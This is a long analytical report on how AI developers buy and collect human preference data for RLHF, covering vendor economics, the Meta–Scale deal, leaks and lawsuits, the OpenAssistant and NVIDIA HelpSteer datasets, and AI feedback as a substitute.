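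Vendors probably have a bigger advantage in checking labelers' work. According to Sacra's short market analysis, *Surge gains from independence and quality*, Surge's system tracks how often each worker gets test questions right, how often they agree with others and how far to trust them. A vendor with records from earlier projects can start with good labelers, while a developer hiring its own may need weeks to find them.

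In an interview summarized in TeamDay's *Surge AI*, Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says the company also tracks typing patterns, whether code works and whether the data improves the customer's model. The last of these is the most useful, but Surge can learn it only if the customer tests this and shares the result.

Vendors give few details about their work for particular developers. Scale AI (2026) said in a press release that its data supports many of the major labs, but named none. The description of Unsupervised Learning's podcast interview *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as Surge's customers. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, dates Surge's work for OpenAI to 2021 and for Anthropic to 2022. Both vendors have an interest in appearing indispensable, because well-known customers help them win others.

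Customers' own statements are better evidence. OpenAI confirmed that it found some of InstructGPT's labelers through Scale. Touvron and colleagues at Meta observed that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different performance in the trained model, but they gave no vendor names or figures, so a newcomer can't use their observation to choose a vendor.

### Six weeks and $500,000

The first difficulty is getting a contract. Vendors can organize only a limited number of people at once. Lambert compares finding a vendor to getting Nvidia's best chips, because contacts and reputation matter so much. A well-known buyer may get a discount on its first batches, since the vendor wants the buyer's name and future business. An unknown buyer may have to wait or try a younger vendor that relies on customers Scale turns away.

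Lambert has heard several times of vendors delivering data under a signed contract only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Other vendors advertised that companies he worked with were their customers, although those companies had never bought anything from them.

The buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions and book the labelers' time. Buyers have to reserve mathematics and coding labelers weeks ahead. If its model isn't ready in time, the buyer can't always postpone the work, because the vendor may have promised the same people to someone else.

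In Lambert's six-week, $500,000 example, the weekly deliveries get larger toward the end. The buyer discards more of the early data and hopes to see a better model by week 4 or 5.

Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought comparisons on this schedule and was disappointed. It was the team's first attempt, and its RLHF process wasn't good enough to produce meaningful gains on its tests. Hugging Face was already well known in AI, which may have helped it get a contract but couldn't make up for the team's inexperience.

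To give the vendor useful feedback, the buyer has to do a lot within days of each delivery:

1. Remove bad comparisons and train a reward model on the rest.
2. Tune the chat model against the reward model, and test the result.
3. If the result is poor, work out whether the labels, the prompts or the training caused it.
4. Correct the instructions, and give labelers a better model to compare.

A buyer still writing its training code can't do the third step, because if the model doesn't improve, the cause could be a bug or a bad batch of data.

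As a made-up example of the harm a delay can do, suppose the six deliveries contain 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the data, and the buyer spots a mistake in the instructions by training on the first one.

| Time needed to train and test | First delivery made under corrected instructions | Data that benefits | Value in a $500,000 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Third | 85% | $425,000 |
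| 2 weeks | Fourth | 70% | $350,000 |
| 3 weeks | Fifth | 50% | $250,000 |
| 4 weeks | Sixth | 25% | $125,000 |

The slowest buyer gets only one delivery made under the corrected instructions. If that delivery reveals a second mistake, it's too late to fix. Someone could read a few hundred comparisons in the first week and catch labelers who misunderstood the task, but reading wouldn't show whether the data improved the model.

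Data also loses value if the buyer can't use it promptly. By the time the training code works, the buyer may have a different model, and the comparisons will no longer be on-policy. Lambert thinks even capable teams probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. He treats this as a normal cost of the business, easier to accept on a budget of $10 million than on one of $500,000.

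The buyer may not be free to publish the data it bought. In Interconnects, Lambert compares this to a shop selling you a sandwich and then telling you whether you can eat it. His team asked for only U.S. labelers, at a higher price, because it couldn't fully see how vendors treated and paid workers elsewhere.

### What did Llama 2's comparisons cost?

Meta has not published what it paid for Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. Lambert first estimated $20 million or more, assuming Meta paid roughly the market rate. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he cut this to about $8 million because he had overlooked that each conversation contained about four turns. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, and he doesn't show how he got $8 million.

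If Meta spent $8 million, each comparison cost about $5.64. At that price, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 89,000 comparisons, a little over half as many as Anthropic published in 2022 and about 6% of Meta's total.

*The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post by jmamath, gives a much lower estimate. It assumes $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, or $300,000 to $670,000 for a million comparisons and $425,000 to $950,000 for Meta's full number. That price is hard to reconcile with the work. In Meta's last batch, a labeler had to write a message and read two answers averaging 259 tokens each, or roughly 390 words in total. If that took three minutes, the labeler's wage alone would be $0.75 per comparison at $15 an hour.

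Lambert's figure may be too high. If the vendor passed on two-thirds of the $5.64, a labeler earning $25 an hour would have had nine minutes for each comparison. That seems generous for an ordinary request, though not for a long conversation or one that required fact-checking. Meta could also have negotiated a discount for such a large order. Even so, Lambert was buying this kind of data himself, and a bill of several million dollars seems more likely than one of several hundred thousand.

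He estimated that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20 million to $45 million, so by his figures the comparisons made up 18% to 40% of the total. Meta published a description of its 14 batches, but few open projects had the budget to repeat them.

### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

Developers give vendors their prompts, their instructions and sometimes access to unreleased models, so they have reason to care who owns the vendor. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The shares carry no votes, and the deal valued Scale at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news item on Scale's new finance chief. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. He stayed on Scale's board and was its chairman by December 2026.

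Meta can't outvote Scale's other owners, but the head of Meta's AI work also chairs Scale, which may hold instructions from Meta's rivals. That could make an OpenAI manager uncomfortable even without evidence of a leak.

OpenAI and Google pulled back from Scale after its deal with Meta, according to Sacra's *Meta Deal Opens Opportunity for Surge*. This is a brief analyst's note, not first-hand reporting, but other evidence supports the claim. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, an article by Palazzolo and Weinberg in The Information, described the deal as an enormous opportunity for Surge, which had no outside investors. Sina Finance lists EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense as Scale customers. Meta is the only developer of leading chat models among them, though the list is only a selection and Scale still says it supplies many of the major labs.

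Scale has since focused more on selling applications to businesses and governments. In the summer of 2026, it hired Francis deSouza, formerly Google Cloud's chief operating officer, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted the appointment as a shift toward business customers. Scale says both of its businesses are growing.

Meta didn't rely on Scale alone, either. Surge's chief still counted Meta as a customer in December 2025, and Mercor was working for Meta in early 2026. Meta probably wouldn't have paid two of Scale's competitors if owning half of Scale had given it all the labeling skill it needed.

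### Do vendors carry know-how between rivals?

A vendor that works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time sees how each of them instructs labelers. Vendors say they don't reuse one customer's data for another, according to Lambert, but customers can't easily check. Vendors have a strong reason to keep the promise, because one caught breaking it could lose all its large customers at once.

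Vendors find it much harder to keep skills separate between clients than to keep data separate. Suppose a project manager has watched one developer's labelers reward vague, hedging answers because the guidelines praised humility. On the next developer's project, the manager will probably suggest different wording, without copying a document or breaking a contract. Labelers also move between projects and take their habits with them.

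Vendors' executives sometimes share lessons in public. Chen said on the podcast that one leading lab's models had got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing. He didn't name the lab, and he sells the evaluation services that might have caught the problem, so telling the story also promotes his business. If it's true, other developers could learn from that lab's mistake without making it themselves.

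Know-how can also spread when employees change jobs. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, and had met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, before leaving Scale (Claims Journal, 2025). Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported that the documents included strategies for a large customer. In the complaint, quoted in The National (2025), Scale called this customer "Customer A" and argued that Mercor wanted to avoid the time and expense of developing its own business strategies.

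Surya Midha, a Mercor co-founder, said that the company was investigating, had no interest in Scale's secrets, and had hired many people who used to work at Scale. Those people could lawfully bring their experience with them, which may have been worth more to Mercor than the files. Scale's allegations, as these outlets describe them, are mostly about how to win and keep a customer, so they are weak evidence that labeling methods were passing from one company to the other.

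Mercor had a different kind of leak in March 2026. Attackers had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published seemed to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the attackers may also have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

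If the Slack messages came from labeling projects, they could reveal more than guidelines do. At both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, researchers settled difficult cases with labelers in chat, and much of that advice may never have been written into a document. But nobody has publicly confirmed that any such messages leaked. Mercor's internal investigation found that the effect on customer and contractor data was "very limited", according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

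Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Contractors also sued Mercor. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one class action alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims. If the claim about training material is true, Mercor's customers were receiving other businesses' knowledge through its contractors, even if they learned nothing about one another.

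Vendors probably spread general skill in recruiting, training and checking labelers, while mostly protecting the contents of particular projects, apart from careless leaks such as the open documents of 2025. A large developer with several vendors gains the most from this. A newcomer can buy some of the same skill, but it still has to get a place in the queue, and the vendor can't tell it whether its training code works.

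### From comparisons to expert work and training environments

Lambert divided the vendors' language work into written answers, preference comparisons and evaluations. He thought leading developers were already buying fewer written answers by the time Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, because their models wrote better ones than people did on all but the most specialized topics. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training at Meta, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF.

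Comparisons have become harder too. Mercor's contractors now include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, who judge answers in areas such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex programming, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. Experts like these can also write a rubric, a checklist for grading answers. For a question about a tax deduction, a lawyer might require that the answer apply the income limit, name the right form and give the deadline. Other people or a model can then grade thousands of answers against the checklist without the lawyer reading each one.

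Vendors also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices a task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, lists copies of Slack, Gmail, Salesforce and other business software among them. A builder can combine several, so a model halfway through writing a program might get a Slack message from a simulated colleague asking for a different feature. If a program can check whether the feature works, nobody has to choose between two answers, but someone still has to invent a realistic task and write a check the model can't cheat.

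Mercor bought Deeptune, one of the companies that build these environments, in July 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Foody had already backed the startup himself. Mercor still does the older work too, supplying the contractors who rate ChatGPT's tone in Project Lily, which no program could easily check.

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's account of a financial document that The Information obtained. Foody said in July that annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. That figure multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, while doubling the half-year total gives about $1.2 billion. In November, EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) relayed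 a report that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it has told investors to expect 56% by 2030. To reach 56%, it would have to pay out a much smaller share of its revenue, perhaps by selling the same environments to several customers.

Fewer figures are available for Mercor's competitors. TeamDay lists Surge at "$1B", apparently in annual revenue, with only 70 employees. According to Lambert, Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months of starting to sell evaluations to companies. In a 2026 talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Sean Cai estimated that each lab spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but he didn't specify what the estimate included. The lower figure is five times Mercor's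 annualized revenue from all its customers, so either he was counting much more than payments to vendors like Mercor, or the estimate is far too high.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop foundation models. Losing one of these customers can hurt, as the break with Meta showed, and a developer can also take the work in-house, as Google has done with some of its labelers. Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it will earn more from AI startups and large ordinary companies than from model developers. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp as customers.

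## How well did outsiders do when they collected human labels themselves?

A team that can't afford a data vendor can ask for volunteers. In 2023 the open project OpenAssistant recruited more than 13,500 of them, and Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released the data and code in *OpenAssistant Conversations*.

### Thirteen thousand volunteers

Some of the volunteers typed requests, some wrote the reply a good assistant would give, and others rated messages or ranked competing replies. The release holds 161,443 messages, about 5% of them synthetic, in 35 languages. It includes 10,968 finished conversations, each branching into several possible replies.

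Under the guidelines, people were supposed to rank replies by factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer was supposed to rank below a correct one and above a wrong one. According to the published settings, three people ranked each set of replies. A voting rule then combined their rankings by accepting majority preferences between pairs of replies, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skipping any that would have created a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Volunteers earned points for their work, and moderators monitored a "Trollboard" of the people who received the most complaints.

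Volunteers also chose their own tasks. Inventing requests was more popular than the harder work of writing careful replies, so 78% of the conversations never got past the first message. A company can pay people to do the dull work, while OpenAssistant could only offer points. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A few heavy users supplied a large share of the data. Some people pasted in ChatGPT's answers. The organizers banned those they caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but conceded that they would have missed some of this text.

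OpenAssistant's most important mistake was probably training its reward models on rankings of replies written by people. It used these rankings because it was already collecting them for quality control. The reward models then had to score a chat model's answers without having been trained on human rankings of such answers. OpenAI had its labelers rank answers written by models and had described this procedure in 2022, so the mistake didn't come from a lack of unpublished know-how.

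RLHF gave mixed results. When language models judged the answers, it raised the rating of OpenAssistant's version of LLaMA 30B by 89 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons against the version without RLHF. But the model's score on a coding test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and its score on a set of OpenAI evaluations barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51. ChatGPT scored 0.72 on the coding test and 0.87 on the OpenAI evaluations. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that they didn't get the uniform gains OpenAI had reported partly because they ranked human-written replies, and they planned to rank their own models' answers next.

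### Copying what the labs had published

Hugging Face bought human data from vendors, as the labs did. The first comparisons it bought disappointed Lambert's team, but it published one purchase, No Robots (2023), a set of 10,000 requests with answers written by people. The mix of tasks almost exactly matches the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT, so an outsider with a budget could reproduce that part of the method from the paper alone. But No Robots contains demonstrations and no comparisons, so it doesn't show whether Hugging Face could have bought good preference data.

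Researchers at Renmin University and the Chinese video company Kuaishou complained that technical reports lacked detail on how to collect good comparisons. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, proposed a procedure of their own:

1. Keep only the prompts on which the current model does noticeably worse than GPT-4, as scored by an existing reward model.
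2. Generate answers with several models, at least one of them as strong as the model in training.
3. Have GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and drop pairs with equal scores or with a very wide gap, such as 5 against 1.
4. Have labelers review what is left.

About 10% of the material drops out at the prompt stage, nearly 60% at GPT-4's filter and almost half of the rest at human review, which leaves roughly 20%. The researchers trained one reward model on about 54,000 pairs that passed GPT-4's filter and another on the roughly 30,000 that survived human review. On four public tests, models trained on the reviewed data scored higher than those trained on the filtered data, by 0.8 points at 13 billion parameters and 1.0 at 65 billion.

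Human review therefore produced a small gain with little more than half the data. They didn't compare this with a random selection of the same size, or measure what the earlier filters contributed. They also don't say who the labelers were, what guidelines they followed or how often they agreed, which are among the details a newcomer would most want from a paper with this complaint. Because the procedure is slow, they recommend it for the later stages of a project and suggest starting with public or AI-labeled data.

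### NVIDIA's second attempt

NVIDIA ran the most successful open collection, after a weak start. For HelpSteer, released in November 2023, about 200 labelers rated answers all from one 43-billion-parameter model, and only one person rated each answer. The labelers had taken a training course and passed trial assignments, and NVIDIA used both manual reviews and automated checks.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed most of this seven months later. NVIDIA hired about 1,000 people in the United States through Scale AI. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely about helpfulness. Each labeler rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. Strictly speaking, these are ratings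 and not preference data, but a developer can use them for the same purpose.

Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had published. NVIDIA removed prompts that its labelers weren't qualified to judge, such as those containing code or written in languages other than English. It sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. People wrote 5.9% of the answers, and the rest came from three generations of NVIDIA's models and from Mistral's Mixtral.

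NVIDIA measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It counts a gap of four points as sixteen times worse than a gap of one. Early in the project, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale then worked through unclear cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the request itself is confusing. Scale reviewed every judgment at least twice and removed people who often disagreed with others. These steps, along with keeping only the three closest ratings, raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of items still in dispute raised it to 0.791. By the end, NVIDIA and Scale had thrown out about half of the judgments they had collected.

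That left 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each. NVIDIA then trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four public datasets and measured the results on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 items that each require a reward model to pick the better of two answers.

| Human data used to train Llama 3 70B | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer, one rating per answer | 66.1% |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 73.9% |
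| OpenAssistant | 79.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |

The volunteers' data scored higher than Anthropic's, and NVIDIA's first dataset came last. NVIDIA used the same training settings for all four, which may have favored HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's prompts were also mostly business tasks with long documents attached, unlike the test prompts, so better checking can't explain all of the 22.7-point rise between NVIDIA's two attempts. Even so, NVIDIA had already written guidelines and trained labelers once, and it still needed a second round to get good data.

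HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt instead of HelpSteer's four, which made the labelers' job easier but limits what others can do with the data. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) speculates that its method showed the smallest gains on HelpSteer2 because researchers couldn't pick the best and worst of several answers.

### How much does filtered agreement tell us?

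During the same project, NVIDIA also asked labelers which answer they preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these choices, with the labelers' written reasons, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Labelers graded each pair of answers from −3 (the first was much better) to 3 (the second was much better). NVIDIA left out zero to keep labelers from staying neutral, but labelers could reject both answers as invalid.

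Three to five people judged each pair. NVIDIA kept the three closest grades, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, and rounded their average to a final grade. This removed 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA also left out of training another 22% whose final grade was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

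The 2-point rule is weaker than it looks because it can't reject a pair graded by five people. Three of the six grades favor each answer, and grades that favor the same answer are never more than 2 points apart. At least three of the five people must favor the same answer, so the pair passes even if they all click at random. Three people clicking at random would pass about 28% of the time. NVIDIA had sent extra labelers to the answers on which ratings differed most, so the rule was probably least effective at filtering the most disputed pairs.

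The filter can also remove the one person who was right. Suppose four programmers compare two scripts and give grades of −3, 1, 2 and 2. The filter drops the −3, and the published grade is 2 with excellent agreement, although the person who chose −3 may have been the only one to run the code. The final kappa therefore partly reflects the filter, and the raw 0.489 is a better guide to the agreement a newcomer will see in its first delivery of labels.

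*Poolwise* (2026), a later analysis of the HelpSteer2 ratings, compared each labeler with the others and estimated the reliability of a single labeler's helpfulness rating at 0.62. This statistic differs from kappa, but it also suggests that individual labelers were less reliable than the headline figure implies.

NVIDIA used the comparisons for a test that can help newcomers decide whether to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. A reward model that ignored the strength of preferences scored 91.5% on RewardBench, as did one that used strength the way Meta had for Llama 2, by forcing wider score gaps for stronger preferences. NVIDIA's own method scored 92.7%. It multiplied the training loss by the grade, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. These differences are small and come from one test.

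NVIDIA combined this method with the earlier ratings and reached 94.1% on October 1, 2024, the highest score among more than 140 reward models. The company had about 1/200 as many comparisons as Meta had collected for Llama 2. A chat model that NVIDIA trained with this reward model also led ArenaHard that day, with a score of 85.0.

### Specialists in 77 countries

HelpSteer2's labelers couldn't judge code or foreign languages, so NVIDIA hired people who could. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Scale AI supplied people with relevant degrees for science questions and working programmers for code, and Translated, a translation company, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. After the same kind of filtering, the dataset had 40,476 comparisons with a kappa of 0.890.

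NVIDIA published the guidelines, including the rules for skipping a task. Labelers had to flag personal information, rate each answer, justify the ratings in 2 to 10 sentences and briefly explain their final choice. The paper also lists where the labelers lived. The programmers, for example, were 25% American, 20% Indian and 15% Egyptian. The paper doesn't report what the labelers earned or what NVIDIA paid the vendors.

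NVIDIA told programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, a sensible guideline that backfired. A reward model trained only on their 8,857 comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which contains no coding prompts, got the same score. NVIDIA attributes this to JudgeBench measuring only correctness, which is probably right, but a buyer that wanted working code would have wasted its money on these comparisons.

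Scale's and Translated's labelers also graded differently, and NVIDIA couldn't fully explain why. Scale's labelers mostly gave firm verdicts, with grades clustering around −2 and 2, while Translated's grades clustered around zero. NVIDIA suggested that Scale might train people to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, were easier. Neither idea fits all the data, because Scale also labeled HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades clustered around zero, and the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too. NVIDIA wrote the guidelines, but part of the labelers' training happened at the vendor, where NVIDIA couldn't see it.

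The reward models scored about 10 points higher on two hard tests than the best previously reported results. NVIDIA then used three reward models to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had scored 62.4 on ArenaHard before this training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Chat model's ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2024 reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, English data only | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
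| HelpSteer3, multilingual data only | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the worst of the three chat models. The English reward model was much more easily swayed by length. Padding the wrong answer cut its accuracy at picking a short correct answer from 84.6% to 59.8%, but cut the multilingual model's only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A language model judges ArenaHard, and if it also favors long answers, some of the English model's advantage there may be due to length. The best chat model scored 87.0 on ArenaHard, compared with 79.3 for OpenAI's May 2024 GPT-4o, but this doesn't establish that people would have preferred it.

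NVIDIA doesn't seem to have released a successor in 2026. Its researchers were still using the HelpSteer series in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest was in-house data, some of which NVIDIA made by prompting a strong model to answer badly.

### Guidelines, money, experience and better models

Published guidelines help, but NVIDIA still had a difficult start with HelpSteer2. It based the guidelines mainly on HelpSteer's, and the early labels had a kappa of only 0.465. Agreement improved because NVIDIA settled unclear cases with the vendor and discarded a lot of work. A newcomer can now copy the guidelines, including the clarifications that were written into them, but would still have to pay for labels it ends up discarding.

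Collecting the labels was expensive for a university but a modest cost for a big company. A HelpSteer3 labeler had to read about 1,000 words on average, counting the conversation and both answers. At perhaps ten minutes per label, three labels for each of the 40,476 comparisons would take about 20,000 hours, or $300,000 to $1 million in wages at $15 to $50 an hour. That estimate excludes the vendor's share and the discarded labels. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks for free, but the organizers had less control over who did them.

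The effect of experience is harder to estimate. Five researchers (Wang, Dong, Zeng, Delalleau and Kuchaiev) co-wrote all four HelpSteer papers, so the people who ran the disappointing first round also ran the later ones. Their employer, NVIDIA, was also training its own large language models, so it was an outsider only in the sense that it had no popular chatbot and no access to the labs' unpublished methods.

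Researchers got better reward models from the same human data when they started from a later or larger base model, which made up some of the difference.

| Human data | Test | Starting model and score | Later or larger model and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | RewardBench | Pythia 1.4B, 70.0% | Llama 3 70B, 79.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | Llama 3 70B, 88.8% | Nemotron-4 340B, 92.0% |
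| HelpSteer2-Preference | RM-Bench | Llama 3.1 70B, 70.7% | Llama 3.3 70B, 77.3% |

In the last row, NVIDIA also changed its training method, so the base model may not explain all 6.6 points. But on the same Llama 3.3 model, replacing HelpSteer2-Preference with all of HelpSteer3 added only 1.2 points, even though HelpSteer3 has four times as many comparisons and used the specialist labelers. NVIDIA got its headline scores by training on selected parts of HelpSteer3 and reporting the part that did best on each test, which inflates the scores somewhat.

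NVIDIA also built on the labs' work. Meta had already tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on its own comparisons before NVIDIA improved it, so the 87.0 partly reflects Meta's labelers and guidelines. Other companies had trained most of the models that generated HelpSteer3's answers, and none of those models existed when OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from versions of GPT-3.

### Why nobody can run a fair comparison

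A fair test of an outsider's labeling skill would give two teams the same base model and budget, but only one team would have a lab's unpublished guidelines and experienced staff. Each team would choose its own prompts and labelers. The same code would then train a chat model on each team's data, and people who had worked for neither team would compare the models without knowing which was which. Ideally, several pairs of teams would do this, since one bad vendor contract could decide the result of a single comparison.

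Outsiders can't run a test in which only the labels differ, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their leading chatbots, and Meta, which has released base models, keeps its comparisons private. Comparing finished products doesn't work either, because GPT-4o and a Llama model tuned by NVIDIA also differ in almost everything else. The closest available substitute is Anthropic's public comparisons. HelpSteer2 beat them by about 15 points, but Anthropic's data dates from 2022 and contains answers from much weaker models.

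One imperfect comparison is with Cohere, a company that sells closed language models. Its May 2024 reward model scored 89.5% on RewardBench, between the 88.8% and 92.0% that NVIDIA got from HelpSteer2 with two base models. But nobody outside Cohere knows how much human data that model used, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* later dropped RewardBench because some of the benchmark's items contain accidental clues to the right answer. A large lab could run a more informative test privately by training one of its own base models on HelpSteer3 and comparing the result with its usual model.

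## Could AI feedback or copied answers replace human know-how?

In 2023 small teams found two ways to train a chat model without collecting human judgments themselves. They could train it to imitate a stronger chatbot's answers, or have a strong model compare answers in place of labelers. Both cost far less than hiring people. In his course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. A $500,000 contract might buy 89,000 human comparisons. At Lambert's estimate, the same number from a model would cost under $900.

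### Copying a chatbot's answers

In March 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on about 52,000 instructions with answers, all written by an OpenAI model descended from InstructGPT. Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, which contained real users' requests as well as OpenAI's answers.

Both teams were doing supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a chatbot. Those answers reflected some of the choices OpenAI had paid its labelers to make. For example, OpenAI told labelers to reward answers that correct a user's false assumption. A team that copies such answers can teach its model to do the same without writing the rule or hiring anyone to apply it. It also copies unwanted habits, such as InstructGPT's excessive hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

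*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved open models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from the proprietary models. Developers were hiring similar workers to compare answers, so a reward model trained on those workers' choices might have missed the same errors.

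The paper also argues that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the other's chatbot without paying for expensive annotation. If so, a newcomer with a strong base model had much less need for a lab's labeling skill. The claim was an extrapolation in 2023, because LLaMA was much weaker than the model behind ChatGPT.

Lambert thinks copied answers have since largely beaten human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so copying is mostly useful for catching up.

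### Using a model as the labeler

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first documented large-scale use of AI feedback. It had two stages:

1. A model answered a prompt, criticized its answer against a written principle, such as whether the answer encouraged violence, and revised it. After several rounds, Anthropic trained the model on the final versions.
2. A model read a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picked the better answer. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and then ran RLHF as usual.

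Anthropic used AI feedback to judge harm and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. People still decided what counted as harmful by writing the principles the AI applied.

UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, gave outsiders an easier starting point. GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of its roughly 64,000 prompts. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, after Lambert's team there had got disappointing results from human comparisons.

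GPT-4 had learned partly from OpenAI's labelers, so Hugging Face was using their judgments secondhand. But human comparisons alone don't make a model a good judge. According to Lambert, models became reliable enough to judge only with GPT-4, and Llama 2 was not good enough, although Meta had trained it on 1.4 million comparisons. A developer can also use its own model as the judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports improving on a supervised model even when that same model was the AI labeler.

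The research institute Ai2 later refined the UltraFeedback method for its open Tülu 3 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how four models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 averaged each answer's four ratings, then paired the answer with the highest average, as the preferred one, with a randomly picked lower-rated answer, as the rejected one. It assembled about 271,000 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model, far more than the 40,476 human comparisons in HelpSteer3.

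Averaging gives every criterion equal weight, whereas OpenAI's guidelines took the type of question into account. Suppose that, for the question about a rash, GPT-4o scores the answer promising a certain cure 5, 5, 4 and 3, and the cautious answer 3, 3, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.25 and 4, so the answer with the false promise wins. Under OpenAI's rule for final evaluations, the cautious answer would win because the question is medical. A team using AI feedback still has to decide how to weigh the criteria, and it can copy OpenAI's rule into the judge's prompt if it knows the rule.

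### Do AI labels train as good a model?

Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summaries, helpful conversations and harmless conversations. Later results are less favorable to AI feedback.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the same pairs with different labels. The pairs came from Anthropic's 2022 conversations and from summaries of Reddit posts, and both datasets already included human labels. Two mixed versions used AI labels but replaced 6% of them with human ones for the conversations and 7% for the summaries. One version replaced labels at random, and the other replaced those where the AI was most likely to be wrong. The researchers used DPO to tune a supervised model on each version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results against that starting model.

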